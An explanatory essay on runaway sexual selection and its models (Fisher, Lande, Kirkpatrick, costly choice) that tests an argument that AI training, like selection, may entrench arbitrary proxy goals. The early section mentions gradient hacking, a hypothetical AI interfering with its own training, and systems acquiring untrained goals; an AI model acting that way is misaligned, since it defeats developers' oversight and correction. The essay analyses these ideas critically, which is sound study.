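# Runaway sexual selection and arbitrary evolved preferences as evidence about the goals of optimized systems

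## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence for it?

The Indian peacock grows a train of long feathers tipped with coloured eyespots, which he raises into a fan and shakes in front of females. Growing the train takes food and energy, and it does nothing obvious to keep him alive. Biologists explain traits like this by sexual selection, the part of evolution that works through differences in mating success rather than survival. In one form of this explanation, runaway sexual selection, a preference for long trains and the trains themselves spread together, each reinforcing the other, and the preference need not serve any further purpose. Some writers on artificial intelligence suggest that if evolution could produce a pointless preference in an animal, training could do the same with an AI system's goals.

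Charles Darwin found ornaments like the peacock's train hard to account for. His *On the Origin of Species* (1859) explained how organisms come to suit their surroundings through natural selection, in which heritable differences that help their bearers survive and reproduce become more common over the generations. In an April 1860 letter to the American botanist Asa Gray, Darwin wrote that the thought of the eye had once chilled him, but that he had got over this and small details of structure now bothered him more. The sight of a feather in a peacock's tail, he wrote, "makes me sick". An eye is intricate, but each improvement in it plausibly helps the animal that has it. It is much harder to say what a better eyespot on a feather is for. Susan Milius observes in *Science News* that the remark was half a joke. Darwin already had the start of an answer, since the *Origin* gives a few pages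 to sexual selection, and he developed it at length in *The Descent of Man* (1871).

### Mate choice, ornaments and preferences

Mate choice occurs whenever members of one sex mate more readily with some partners than with others. Females usually do the choosing. In *Back to the Basics of Mate Choice*, Rodríguez attributes this to the effect of extra matings on an animal's number of offspring, which tends to keep rising for males but levels off sooner for females. A female therefore does better to accept only some of the males who court her. An ornament is a trait, such as a colour, song or dance, that raises mating success because the other sex prefers it. A mate preference is the disposition to mate more readily with partners that show the trait.

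A preference may be a state of mind, but the definition doesn't require it to be one. Rodríguez points out that Darwin meant two things by an animal's sense of beauty. Sometimes he meant only that certain males excite a female more than others do. Elsewhere he supposed that she feels something during the display, a weaker form of what a person feels on hearing music. The mechanism behind a preference can be very small, since five neurons are enough to make a filter that responds to one rhythm of pulses in a signal.

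For mate choice to change a population over the generations, the ornament has to be heritable. That means that some of the differences between individuals come from differences in their genes, so that offspring tend to resemble their parents. If some peacocks had longer trains only because they had eaten better, females could go on choosing long trains for ever without lengthening the trains of the next generation. The same condition applies to the preference, if it is to evolve genetically along with the ornament. (Animals can also learn preferences from one another, which is a separate route.)

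### Darwin and Wallace

Darwin explained the peacock's train by proposing that peahens like it, but he did not claim to know why they do. *Darwin Versus Wallace* (Davis and Arnocky, 2022) reproduces a passage in which he found it no easier to explain why certain colours give pleasure than why certain flavours do, though he thought inherited habit played some part. He argued that if females preferred the more ornamented males generation after generation, males would become more ornamented.

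Alfred Russel Wallace, who had independently arrived at natural selection, at first accepted Darwin's idea that female choice shaped male ornaments, but turned against it from about 1876. Wallace's *Darwinism* (1889) attributes the peacock's plumes to surplus vigour. On this account, healthy, mature males grow long feathers and erect them when excited, and females respond to the vigour, not to small differences in pattern. Wallace also argued that a preference for mere ornament would be either ineffective or superfluous, because natural selection kills most young birds every year and leaves only the best. If the most ornamented males are not also the fittest in other ways, they will die out despite the preference. If they are the fittest, natural selection would have favoured them anyway.

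The first half of the dilemma does not hold as it stands, because a male can survive less well and still leave more young. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that plain males have an 80 per cent chance of living to breed and then sire four offspring, while ornamented males have a 60 per cent chance and sire eight. Plain males average 3.2 offspring and ornamented males 4.8, so the ornament spreads despite the extra deaths. But the example assumes that females prefer ornamented males, and Wallace was right that this leaves a gap, since it does not explain why the preference would arise or last if choosing a showy mate brings a female nothing. In 1930, in passages reprinted in Memorial University's *Runaway Sexual Selection*, R. A. Fisher replied that a heritable preference and the ornament it favours must advance together.

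The dispute between Darwin's and Wallace's views has never quite ended, and Richard Prum, a Yale ornithologist, is Darwin's most prominent modern ally. Prum (2012), in *Aesthetic evolution by mate choice*, reads Darwin's talk of taste as a serious hypothesis that preferences can evolve for traits that bring the chooser no additional benefit. He regards most current theory as a modern version of Wallace's view, because it explains ornaments as advertisements of health, good genes or some other quality. Rodríguez judges that decades of research have produced support of varying strength for many explanations of mate choice, but no consensus on any of them. Citing the peacock as a settled case of a purposeless taste therefore means taking a side in an open dispute.

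### The argument from peahens to machines

Ryan Kidd's April 2022 post *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?* gives a compact version of the argument about AI. Gradient hacking is a hypothetical event in which an AI system interferes with its own training. Kidd answers no, because nothing in a population of peafowl steers the process on purpose. He still thinks runaway selection shows how a search that proceeds by small local improvements can reach an outcome that depends on its path, with an entrenched proxy goal and harmful traits that follow from it.

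A broader version of the claim appears in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It compares AI developers to natural selection, and its examples are squirrels that hoard nuts and people who crave sugar. The craving for sugar once tracked calories and misleads people now because their surroundings have changed, whereas a preference that spread by runaway selection may never have tracked anything. Such preferences, if they exist, would be more extreme examples.

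Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Selection is an optimization process: out of many variants it retains those that do better by some criterion.
2. Selection has entrenched mate preferences that have no functional target.
3. Which preferences became entrenched depended on history, and not on the criterion alone.
4. The training of AI systems resembles selection in the respects that matter here.
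5. Trained systems may therefore acquire arbitrary goals, as the orthogonality thesis allows.

The orthogonality thesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who states it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis implies that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply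 that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal.

### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

Much of the argument hangs on the word "arbitrary", which covers three separate claims about a preference.

A preference is arbitrary in content when the trait it favours signals nothing useful. This is close to the definition in Prum's *Coevolutionary aesthetics in human and biotic artworlds* (2013), which is attractiveness unrelated to any naturally selected advantage for the chooser. The peacock's eyespots are a famous candidate, but the evidence conflicts. Milius recounts that Marion Petrie and a colleague made males less attractive by clipping eyespots out of their trains, and attractive again by putting them back. Petrie also found that the young of males with larger eyespots survive better, which Carleton University's *Choosing between two males* takes as a sign that the train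 is an honest signal. In 2008, Mariko Takahashi and her colleagues reported on a seven-year study of feral peafowl in a Japanese park, where neither the number of eyespots nor the length or symmetry of the train correlated with a male's health or mating success. The lack of a link to health would support arbitrary content if the peahens preferred more elaborate trains, but the lack of a link to mating success suggests they may not have had that preference.

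Arbitrariness in outcome is the claim that another preference could equally well have evolved. Milius describes biologists wondering why a blue spot became alluring and a purple stripe did not evolve instead. The great argus belongs to the pheasant family, as peafowl do, and the male courts with enlarged wing feathers, on which rows of shaded spots look like balls in sockets. Perhaps peafowl could have evolved a preference for such feathers, or perhaps something about their habitat or their eyes ruled it out.

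Finally, a preference can be arbitrary in the sense that it harms the chooser, by lowering her own survival or fecundity. Darwin repeated a report of several peahens that, kept from a male they admired, went unmated for a whole season rather than accept another. This is only an anecdote, but it describes harm to the chooser. People often point instead to the burden of the train, which the male carries. Even that burden is in doubt. Davis and Arnocky cite work in which the train did not appear to slow peacocks down, and other work suggesting that its colours are inconspicuous to most mammals that hunt birds.

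Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. Suppose a sick bird can grow neither a good blue spot nor a good purple stripe. A female could then learn something about a male's health from either marking, and accident might decide which one a population came to prefer. The outcome would be arbitrary, but the content of the preference would still be useful. Conversely, if birds already notice blue because their food is blue, every population might come to prefer blue males, even though females learn nothing about a male from his being blue. In this case, which biologists call sensory bias, the content is arbitrary but the outcome was close to inevitable.

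Harm to survival or reproduction is the easiest of the three kinds of evidence to misread. The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that an ornament remains a reliable signal only because it is a handicap that weak males cannot bear. If he is right, the burden of a peacock's train is a reason to expect that the train does carry information. A harmful preference is no more decisive, since a peahen that goes a season without breeding may be waiting for a mate whose chicks survive better.

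### What would count for or against each premise

Hardly anyone denies that selection optimizes something, but it is less clear what. In the seed beetle *Callosobruchus maculatus*, the male's spiked sex organ injures females. According to Milius, Göran Arnqvist of Uppsala University concluded that the beetles would have more young if males lost the spikes. Whatever advantage the spikes gave individual males, they did not benefit the population. Mate choice makes the target harder to identify, because it favors whatever females currently prefer, and that preference also evolves. Evidence that ornaments move predictably towards current preferences from different starting points would support Premise 1. The premise would be less useful to the argument if a drifting, self-referential target is so unlike a fixed one that "optimization" means something different in each case.

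Premise 2, on preferences without a function, requires that what is preferred be arbitrary. The best support would be a heritable preference that lasts for many generations even though the ornament doesn't predict the male's health, the help he gives, or how well his offspring do. A reliable link to any of these would weaken the premise, though by how much depends on when the link arose. Rodríguez argues that elaborate ornaments come to reflect their bearers' condition because they take so many resources to build, even where females never gained from choosing by condition. So even if an ornament is informative today, the preference for it may have begun when it was not. The rival view, the handicap hypothesis, is also hard to refute. Davis and Arnocky complain that people can read a positive, negative or absent relation between ornament and health as support for it.

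Premise 3 concerns arbitrariness in outcome, and the natural way to test it is to compare populations. Prum (2013) predicts that populations should differ much less in their ornaments and preferences if natural selection for honest signals shaped the preferences than if ornaments and preferences simply evolved together. Populations that live in similar conditions but have come to prefer different things would support a role for history, as would laboratory lines that start alike, live under the same regime and diverge. If the lines converged, or if the differences between wild populations followed the local light or predators, there would be less for history to explain. Divergence alone would not settle premise 2, since two populations can evolve different honest signals.

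Premise 4 is about mechanism. Developers train most current AI systems by gradient descent, which changes a network's internal numbers in small steps, each in the direction that reduces a measured error. Kidd himself lists differences from sexual selection. Gradient descent has no population of mates, and he thinks it is probably less noisy and less likely to get stuck in a poor local solution. Developers, like animal breeders, can also inspect the results and change the process, whereas natural selection has no one overseeing it. The strongest support for the premise would be a feedback loop in real training, in which a system's outputs alter the standard that scores them and the standard in turn alters the system. If the standard stays fixed, or if people outside the loop keep correcting it, training only weakly resembles runaway selection, although it might still produce odd goals in some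 other way.

Bostrom's thesis is not evidence for the conclusion, premise 5, because it concerns which agents are possible, not which ones training is likely to produce. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) grants that a brilliant agent with a petty goal could exist but disputes that realistic training and competition would lead to one. Repeated training runs would provide more direct evidence on that question than peafowl do. Suppose developers trained several systems on the same data with the same scoring, changing only the random starting values. If the systems acquired different lasting preferences that nobody had trained for, that would strengthen the conclusion considerably. It would weaken the conclusion as much if the systems kept arriving at the goal the developers had intended.

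## How can selection favour a preference that serves no function?

R. A. Fisher, the English statistician and geneticist, addressed the gap that Wallace found in Darwin's theory. He argued that a preference that gives a female no benefit can still spread if her offspring inherit it along with an ornament that is itself spreading.

### Fisher's argument

Fisher addressed the problem in a 1915 paper, *The Evolution of Sexual Preference*, and again in 1930 in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*. His account starts with a useful preference. If a slightly longer tail helps a bird fly better, a female who happens to prefer longer tails will tend to have longer-tailed sons, and more of them will survive. Those sons also carry the genes for her preference, although they don't use them, so the preference spreads along with longer tails.

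As the taste becomes common, long-tailed males gain a further advantage because more females want them. This advantage continues after tails reach the best length for flying. A male whose tail is a little too long flies slightly worse but mates more often, so tails keep getting longer, and the females with the most extreme tastes keep having the sons with the most mates. *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism* (Lande and Arnold, 1985) places the start of the runaway at the point where preferences become strong enough to override natural selection for the males that survive best. After that, the preference picks out males who are popular because of the preference itself, and no longer picks out good fliers. So a preference can start out tracking something useful and later stop doing so. According to Memorial University's summary, Fisher expected the process to end when the ornament's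 disadvantages, or the limits on how far females can choose, outweighed the gain in matings.

Fisher published this as a verbal argument, and Grether and Hopkins (2024), in *Sexual Selection and Speciation*, note that biologists took another fifty years to model it formally and test it. *Fisher's lost model of runaway sexual selection* (Henshaw and Jones, 2020) recovers a quantitative model from Fisher's private letters to the physicist Charles Galton Darwin. The model contains inconsistencies that make Fisher's numerical results unreliable, but the corrected version does produce runaway selection. Depending on the starting values, ornaments and preferences grow exponentially, grow faster than exponentially, or grow until selection has used up the genetic variation.

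### Why choosing links the genes

The argument depends on a link between the genes for an ornament and the genes for liking it. Mate choice creates this link by itself, even though tail feathers develop separately from the parts of the brain that respond to them and the genes may well be on different chromosomes.

Suppose half the males have long tails and half the females prefer them. If these choosy females mate with long-tailed males three times out of four and the other females mate at random, three quarters of the choosy females' offspring will have a long-tailed father, compared with half of the other females' offspring. Genes for choosiness and genes for long tails will therefore occur together in the same offspring more often than expected by chance.

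Veller, Muralidhar and Haig (2020), in *On the logic of Fisherian sexual selection*, compare a gene for a mating preference to a "greenbeard" gene, a hypothetical gene that gives its bearers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. The preference gene makes a female mate with ornamented males, who carry the same gene more often than other males do, so her choice tends to multiply copies of the gene.

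Part of the link arises because an ornamented male is more likely than average to have had a choosy mother and an ornamented father. He then carries the preference gene on the chromosomes from his mother and the ornament gene on those from his father. When he makes sperm, the shuffling of his chromosomes can put both genes into the same sperm cell, creating a second association. Veller and colleagues found in simulations that the two associations contribute equally to the spread of the preference when the genes are free to shuffle. Shuffling also separates the genes, so the link lasts only because female choice renews it each time the animals breed. If females began to mate at random, it would fade within a few generations.

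Geneticists can measure the genetic link between an ornament and the preference for it. Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, describe a method in which many males each father young, and each male's point on a graph shows the average ornament of his sons and the average preference of his daughters. The spread of the points along the ornament axis gives the genetic variance of the ornament, G, and the spread along the preference axis gives the genetic variance of the preference, H. If the points slope upwards, meaning that fathers of highly ornamented sons also tend to have choosy daughters, the genetic covariance, B, is positive.

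### Lande's model

Russell Lande put Fisher's argument into equations in *Models of speciation by sexual selection on polygenic traits* (1981). He tracked the average ornament z and the average preference y from one generation to the next, assuming that many genes of small effect contribute to each, that only males show the ornament, and that only females express the preference.

Lande's other assumptions make the preference as useless as possible. Males contribute only sperm. Every female mates, and she has the same number of young whichever male she picks. Choosing does not reduce her fitness either, an assumption that matters a great deal. Selection therefore never acts on the preference directly. It acts on the male's ornament, which affects whether he survives to breed and how many females then accept him. Lande also assumed that selection is weak enough for new mutations to replace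 the genetic variation it removes, so G, H and B stay constant.

The changes in one generation are then

Δz = ½Gβ

Δy = ½Bβ

where β is the net selection on the ornament. It measures how steeply a male's reproductive success rises with the size of his ornament, counting survival and mating together. The half is there because selection acts only on males, who are half of the parents. The equation for y has no term for any benefit of choosing. If B were zero the average preference would not move at all, however strongly females favoured long tails.

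To find β one has to say how females choose. Lande considered three kinds of preference. With an absolute preference, a female has an ideal ornament size in mind and likes males less the further they are from it. With a relative preference, her ideal is a certain amount above or below the average male. With an open-ended preference she likes each male better the bigger his ornament, and y measures how much better. Kuijper, Pen and Weissing (2012), in *A Guide to Sexual Selection Theory*, work through the open-ended case, which has the simplest algebra. Let survival be best at an ornament size of zero (which can stand for a tail of ordinary length) and fall away on either side in a bell curve of width ω. Then

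β = y − z/ω²

The term y represents selection by female choice, which favours bigger ornaments. The term z/ω² represents selection for survival, which favours the optimum and gets stronger the further the average male is from it.

Evolution stops when β is zero, which happens whenever y = z/ω². On a graph of preference against ornament, these points form a straight line, the line of equilibria. A population can stay at any point on it, whether it has ordinary tails and no preference or enormous tails and a preference just strong enough to make up for the deaths they cause. Lande and Arnold explain that however far the average male is from his best size for survival, some strength of preference will exactly offset the difference, and no selection on the preference itself favours one such balance over another.

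On the line of equilibria, females do not benefit from their preference even through attractive sons, the advantage Fisher proposed. Lower survival offsets the extra matings a son gains from a slightly longer tail, so the sons of choosy females leave no more young on average than other males do. The preference spread earlier, while the population was still approaching the line and long-tailed sons left more young than average.

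Where a population ends up on the line depends on where it started, a property called path dependence. Dividing one equation by the other gives Δy/Δz = B/G, so selection always moves a population along a straight path of slope B/G. Selection therefore never changes the quantity y − (B/G)z. Two populations that start with different values of this quantity can never reach the same equilibrium, even if their genetics and environments are otherwise identical.

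Whether the population reaches the line depends on two slopes. For each unit the ornament grows, the preference must grow by 1/ω² to offset the extra loss of survival. Through inheritance, it actually grows by B/G. If B/G is less than 1/ω², the preference grows too little to offset the loss, so the net pull weakens and the population slows as it nears the line. In the runaway case, where B/G is greater than 1/ω², the preference grows more than is needed, so the net pull strengthens and the population moves away from the line ever faster.

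Mead and Arnold compare the stable line to a ball resting in a valley and the unstable one to a ball perched on a ridge. They point out that ornaments can become very exaggerated in either case, so an enormous train isn't by itself evidence of a runaway. A runaway is also compatible with the good-genes account, since Mead and Arnold found that it can occur in every model of this family, including those in which the ornament reveals a male's quality.

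The process can work even though daughters also inherit genes for the ornament, such as a peacock's long train, and have no use for it. Lande and Arnold added a female version of the ornament to the model, with its own best size for survival, and found that the line of equilibria did not move. The condition for a runaway was also unchanged, provided that the link between preference and ornament came only from choice, though selection on females slowed the runaway. When the same genes largely control the trait in both sexes, females at first evolve showy versions nearly as fast as males do. If the line is stable, females then slowly return to the size best for their survival, while males stay ornamented.

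### A worked example

We measure the ornament in standard deviations, so a male at z = 1 is one standard deviation above the best size for survival. We assume that half of the variance is genetic, so G = 0.5, and set ω² to 25, which makes β = y − 0.04z. We set the genetic variance of the preference, H, to 0.01. These values are invented, but they make selection weak at first, as the model requires.

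If males start at the survival optimum, z = 0, and the average preference is 0.2, a female is about 22 per cent more likely to accept a male than a rival whose ornament is one unit smaller. The net selection β is then 0.2. With B = 0.01, the ornament grows by 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 in the first generation and the preference by 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001. In each generation after that, the stronger preference raises β by 0.005β, and the larger ornament's added harm to survival lowers it by 0.01β. So β shrinks by 0.5 per cent a generation, and the distance to the line halves about every 140 generations.

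The quantity that selection leaves unchanged determines where the population settles. Here B/G is 0.02 and the line has a slope of 0.04, so the final ornament is the starting preference divided by the difference between them, 0.02. A starting preference of 0.2 leads to an ornament of 10, and a preference of 0.1 leads to an ornament of 5. A population that starts at −0.1, where females slightly prefer small ornaments, settles at −5, with tails shorter than is best for survival. On the bell curve, the average male at an ornament of 10 has only about a seventh of the survival chances of a male at the optimum, while at 5 or −5 he has about 61 per cent.

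If B is instead 0.03 and everything else stays the same, the growth in preference adds 0.015β each generation and the reduction in survival still subtracts 0.01β. β therefore grows by 0.5 per cent a generation without limit. The table shows two populations that both start at z = 0 and y = 0.2.

| Generation | Ornament, B = 0.01 | Preference, B = 0.01 | Ornament, B = 0.03 | Preference, B = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
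| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 140 | 5.0 | 0.30 | 10.1 | 0.81 |
| 280 | 7.5 | 0.35 | 30.4 | 2.02 |
| 420 | 8.8 | 0.38 | 71.2 | 4.47 |

Runaway selection can also shrink an ornament. With B = 0.03, a population whose ornament is 10 needs a preference of 0.4 to stay there. If its preference is only 0.3, the ornament shrinks. The preference then falls faster than the ornament's harm to survival does, so the ornament keeps shrinking past the survival optimum.

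By generation 280, the average male in the model has about one hundred-millionth of the survival chances of a male at the optimum. Long before that, the population would have died out or something the equations leave out would have stopped the runaway, so the right-hand columns are not a forecast. The model is useful for showing when a runaway begins, but it provides little information about how one ends.

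### How strong can the link get?

The two values of B in the example correspond to genetic correlations (B divided by the square root of G × H) of about 0.14 and 0.42, and the runaway begins at a correlation of about 0.28. Both values of B are assumptions, as B is in Lande's model. But if choice creates B, only some values of B are possible.

Xu, Lerch and Servedio (2023), in *The Fisher process of sexual selection with the coevolution of preference strength*, let the genetic covariance between trait and preference evolve. For absolute preferences, they found that it settles near half the product of G (the genetic variance in the trait), H (the genetic variance in the preference) and the strength of the preference, defined as how quickly a female's interest drops as a male departs from her ideal. Runaway requires the covariance divided by G to exceed the slope of the line of equilibria, which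 is always greater than 1 for absolute preferences. Females would then have to differ widely compared with the range of males each of them tolerates, which is incompatible with weak selection. Xu and colleagues concluded that the line is always stable when the strength of the preference is fixed. Hall, Kirkpatrick and West (2000), in *Runaway Sexual Selection When Female Preferences Are Directly Selected*, likewise found that absolute preferences run away only if females differ greatly in what they like, and that open-ended preferences are much more prone to runaway.

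The worked example has open-ended preferences, and the same reasoning gives it a B of about ½ × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025, a quarter of the smaller value used above and a twelfth of the larger. A runaway would require H to be above 0.08, eight times its earlier value, so the population in the example would not run away. A runaway isn't impossible with open-ended preferences, though. In a version where the strength of the preference could also evolve, Xu and colleagues found that the equilibria were always unstable.

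The population would still have no unique equilibrium. With B at 0.0025, a population that starts with a preference of 0.2 settles at an ornament of about 5.7. With B at zero, it would settle at 5, because the preference would stay at 0.2 and the ornament would evolve to suit it. The line of equilibria exists because the preference is neutral, and the feedback between preference and ornament only changes how far along the line a population travels. People who cite runaway selection for its arbitrary outcomes are therefore relying mostly on the preference's neutrality rather than on the runaway.

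Roff and Fairbairn (2014), in *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, tested Lande's model by simulating populations of 10,000 individuals, with a hundred genes for each trait. Lande let every female compare all the males in the population. Roff and Fairbairn let her inspect at most 5, 20 or 100, since field studies suggest that females look at fewer than five males on average (peahens at about three). Sampling so few males makes mating closer to random and weakens the genetic correlation between preference and ornament. The correlations that arose were generally below 0.2. Lande's condition still predicted well which populations would run away, except when females had relative preferences and the ornament was under natural selection. Roff and Fairbairn concluded that rapid joint evolution of preferences and ornaments is unlikely in nature, though most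 likely in species whose males gather to display. The process is therefore slow and easily disturbed, but the line of equilibria still exists.

### Kirkpatrick's version with two genes

A year after Lande's paper, Mark Kirkpatrick's *Sexual selection and the evolution of female choice* (1982) presented a model that does not assume constant variances. One gene determines whether a male has the ornament, and another determines whether a female prefers it. Each individual carries one copy of each gene, rather than two as birds do. The ornament reduces a male's chance of survival by a fraction *s*, and a choosy female who meets one male of each kind is *a* times as likely to mate with the ornamented male as with the other.

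This model has a line of equilibria too. With the invented values s = 0.2 and a = 3, Kuijper and colleagues' formula for the line implies that the ornament dies out if fewer than 12.5 per cent of females are choosy, and takes over completely if more than 30 per cent are. In between, both kinds of male persist, in a mixture that depends on the frequency of the preference. The lower limit matches Fisher's 1915 prediction that the preference has to be fairly common before the ornament can spread. In this model, a rare preference can become that common only by chance or because it is useful in itself.

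Kirkpatrick's model can't show the runaway, because a male either has the ornament or lacks it, and once every male has it, it can't become more exaggerated. Veller and colleagues simulated the version with two copies of each gene, starting with the ornament gene at 5 per cent. When the preference gene began at 25 per cent, the ornament quickly spread to the whole population, and when it began at 15 per cent, the ornament died out. In both cases the preference then stopped changing, because females no longer had different males to choose between. The preference kept changing for thousands of generations only when mutation maintained both kinds of male.

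The two-copy version also weakens one piece of support for Lande's result. Veller and colleagues note that stable lines of equilibria are typical of the single-copy model but do not appear in most two-copy versions. Kirkpatrick's model is therefore not independent confirmation that birds must have such a line. Lande's own model is better support, since it has many genes and applies to animals with two copies of each, although it assumes that the genetic variances stay constant.

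### Drift along the line

Real populations are finite, so their averages change a little every generation through chance differences in which animals breed and which of their genes they pass on. Biologists call this genetic drift. If drift pushes a population off a stable line, selection brings it back, but as Roff and Fairbairn note, not necessarily to the same point. Drift along the line leaves β at zero, so selection does not correct it and the population can wander along the line.

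Lande worked out how far. Suppose that many identical populations start at the same point on the line. After t generations the variance of the average ornament among them is approximately

H(1 − r²)t / [N(k − B/G)²]

where r is the genetic correlation, k is the slope of the line and N is the effective population size, which is roughly the number of breeding animals. In the worked example with B = 0.01, populations of 5,000 that all began with ordinary tails and no preference would have a standard deviation of about 5 in their average ornament after 5,000 generations. With the B of 0.0025 that choice could sustain, it would be about 3. A stronger link makes the populations spread further apart, because the closer B/G comes to the slope of the line, the further a small accidental change in preference carries the ornament. Here the feedback amplifies chance even though no runaway takes place.

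Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues (2009), in *Drift Promotes Speciation by Sexual Selection*, simulated this for absolute preferences and a stable line. They ran 10,000 pairs of populations for each of 324 combinations of values, starting both members of each pair at the survival optimum, and calculated how readily females from one population would mate with males from the other. In some of the simulations, populations of 1,000 or more diverged so far within about a thousand generations that they would hardly interbreed, even without any difference in climate, food or predators. But Uyeda and colleagues used genetic correlations between 0.6 and 0.9, which they thought consistent with breeding experiments but which are far higher than those that usually arose in Roff and Fairbairn's simulations. By Lande's formula, lower correlations would generally slow the divergence without stopping it.

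The same simulations are evidence that the populations had not settled on their different tastes. Pairs of populations often drifted apart and then back towards each other, so their reluctance to interbreed rose and fell. Selection keeps the ornament and the preference in balance with each other, but nothing in the model keeps a population at a particular taste. Kidd's comparison with AI involves an entrenched proxy goal, and a preference on a stable line isn't entrenched in that sense.

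Heywood (1989), in *Sexual selection by the handicap mechanism*, points out that Fisher's mechanism puts no net selection on the preference when a population is on the line of equilibria, so any other selection on female choice will drive the population along the line in a definite direction. In Lande's model, even a very small advantage or disadvantage to choosing would be enough, because no other force opposes it.

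## Does the arbitrariness survive when choosing is costly?

A female who compares several males spends time and energy that could have gone into eggs, and she risks meeting a predator. Lande's model omits these costs. Day (2000), in *Sexual selection and the evolution of costly female preferences*, explains that in models of this kind any cost to the preference, however small, leaves a single equilibrium with no preference and no exaggerated ornament.

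Arbitrary tastes may still persist, because a population can take a very long time to reach equilibrium. Theorists have also found several forces, missing from the simplest models of costly choice, that can maintain a costly preference.

### What a small cost does

We can add a cost to the worked example by letting direct selection act on the preference, meaning selection on the preference for its own effects on females. We set its strength to −cy. A female who mates at random then pays nothing, and a female pays more the further her preference lies from zero in either direction. The changes in one generation become

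Δz = ½(Gβ − Bcy)

Δy = ½(Bβ − Hcy)

where β is y − 0.04z, as before. The cost appears in the equation for the ornament too, because choosy females tend to carry genes for large ornaments. When they leave fewer young, some of those genes go with them.

With c = 0.01, a female with a preference of 0.4 has only about 0.08 per cent fewer young than a female who mates at random. Yet unless the genetic correlation is perfect, both averages stop changing only where β and cy are both zero. The preference must therefore be zero, and without a preference the ornament settles at the size best for survival, so there is now one equilibrium instead of a line of them.

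The population gets there indirectly. If it starts with ordinary tails and a preference of 0.2, with B at 0.01, selection on the ornament is at first so much stronger than selection on the preference that the cost hardly matters. The ornament peaks at 9.3 after about 800 generations, close to the 10 it would have reached without the cost. The population then slowly moves back, staying just below the old line, as the ornament and the preference both halve about every 7,000 generations, or 14,000 years for a bird with a two-year generation. With the B of 0.0025 that choice could sustain, the half-life is longer, at about 12,000 generations.

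Genetic drift can also undo much of the collapse to a single equilibrium. A cost pulls drifting populations back, but at c = 0.01 the pull is so weak that the average ornament would vary around zero across populations of 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 5 (about 4 with the smaller B). In populations a hundred times as large, the standard deviation would be a tenth of that. So the single equilibrium describes the average of many small populations better than it describes any one of them.

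### What could hold a costly preference in place

One possible reason a costly preference persists is that mutations may shrink ornaments more often than they enlarge them, since an elaborate ornament is probably easier to spoil than to improve. According to Day, Andrew Pomiankowski and colleagues showed in 1991 how such a bias can maintain the preference. Mutation keeps the average ornament slightly too small, so males with larger ornaments have more offspring, and choosy females gain enough through their sons to offset the cost of choosing.

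If mutation shrinks the ornament by an amount u each generation, the preference settles at

y = 2uB / [c(GH − B²)]

With u = 0.001 and the other values unchanged, the equilibrium is a preference of 0.41 and an ornament of 10.1. The table gives the average ornament in populations that start at z = 0 with different preferences.

| Generation | Cost only, y starts at 0.2 | Cost only, y starts at −0.1 | Cost and mutation, y starts at 0.2 | Cost and mutation, y starts at −0.1 |
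|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 800 | 9.3 | −4.7 | 9.7 | −4.3 |
| 8,000 | 4.7 | −2.3 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 15,000 | 2.3 | −1.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| 22,000 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 10.1 | 8.3 |

In the last column, the population starts with females who prefer small ornaments and ends with females who prefer enormous ones. Mutation has kept a pointless preference in the population, but the final preference no longer depends on the starting one.

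This mechanism can bear only limited cost. If c is ten times as large, the equilibrium ornament falls from 10.1 to 0.9. If instead B is 0.0025, it falls to 2.4. Ryabko, Vaca and Pazoca (2023), in *Beauty beacon*, likewise note that realistic mutation biases sustain only very small costs.

Day's own proposal replaces mutation with migration. Suppose the best tail length for survival varies across a species' range. Migrants keep bringing in genes unsuited to the local conditions, so males are never quite at the local optimum, and selection on their tails also shifts the female preference. The average preference across the whole range is still zero, but females prefer longer tails in some places and shorter ones in others. The local preference carries no information about a male's quality, though a biologist who knew how the best tail length varied across the range could in principle predict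 that preference.

All of this assumes that mating at random is the easiest option for a female. It may not be, since a conspicuous male could be quicker to find than a dull one. CSHL Press' *Evolution of Female Preferences* puts the end point at whichever preference is best for females, which is generally not the one that is best for male survival. The line of equilibria still collapses to a point, but males at that point may be heavily ornamented.

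### Runaways and endless cycles

A runaway can still happen when choosing is costly. In the equations above, the equilibrium is unstable whenever B is greater than Gk + cH, where k is the slope of the old line. In the worked example, a c of 0.01 raises the threshold only from 0.02 to 0.0201. To stop the runaway at B = 0.03, c would have to exceed 1, and a female with a preference of 0.4 would then lose about 8 per cent of her young. Hall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion under much more general assumptions about genes and mate choice. They found that direct selection on the preference makes a runaway less likely, but that one can still happen if choosy females mate with highly ornamented males consistently enough.

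When survival costs stop such a runaway, the ornament and the preference can keep changing. In a 1995 model, Yoh Iwasa and Andrew Pomiankowski replaced the usual bell curve for male survival with a plateau, so that a tail can differ a fair amount from its best length with almost no effect on survival, and only larger differences are dangerous. Near the optimum k is close to zero, so a runaway needs only B > cH, and in the worked example even a B of 0.0025 is 25 times that threshold. The ornament grows until survival losses halt it. The cost of choosing then slowly weakens the preference until it no longer offsets those losses, and the ornament shrinks past the optimum and runs away in the other direction. Females never stay indifferent, because any slight preference starts the process again.

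Pomiankowski and Iwasa (1998), in *Runaway ornament diversity caused by Fisherian sexual selection*, extended this to several ornaments and found that preferences either settle at a stable equilibrium or keep cycling. Mead and Arnold point out that different local conditions could lead related populations to follow different cycles, and suggest this might help explain the variety of ornaments in newts, jumping spiders and birds that display in groups. They also found cycles in models with good genes and those where the sexes' interests conflict.

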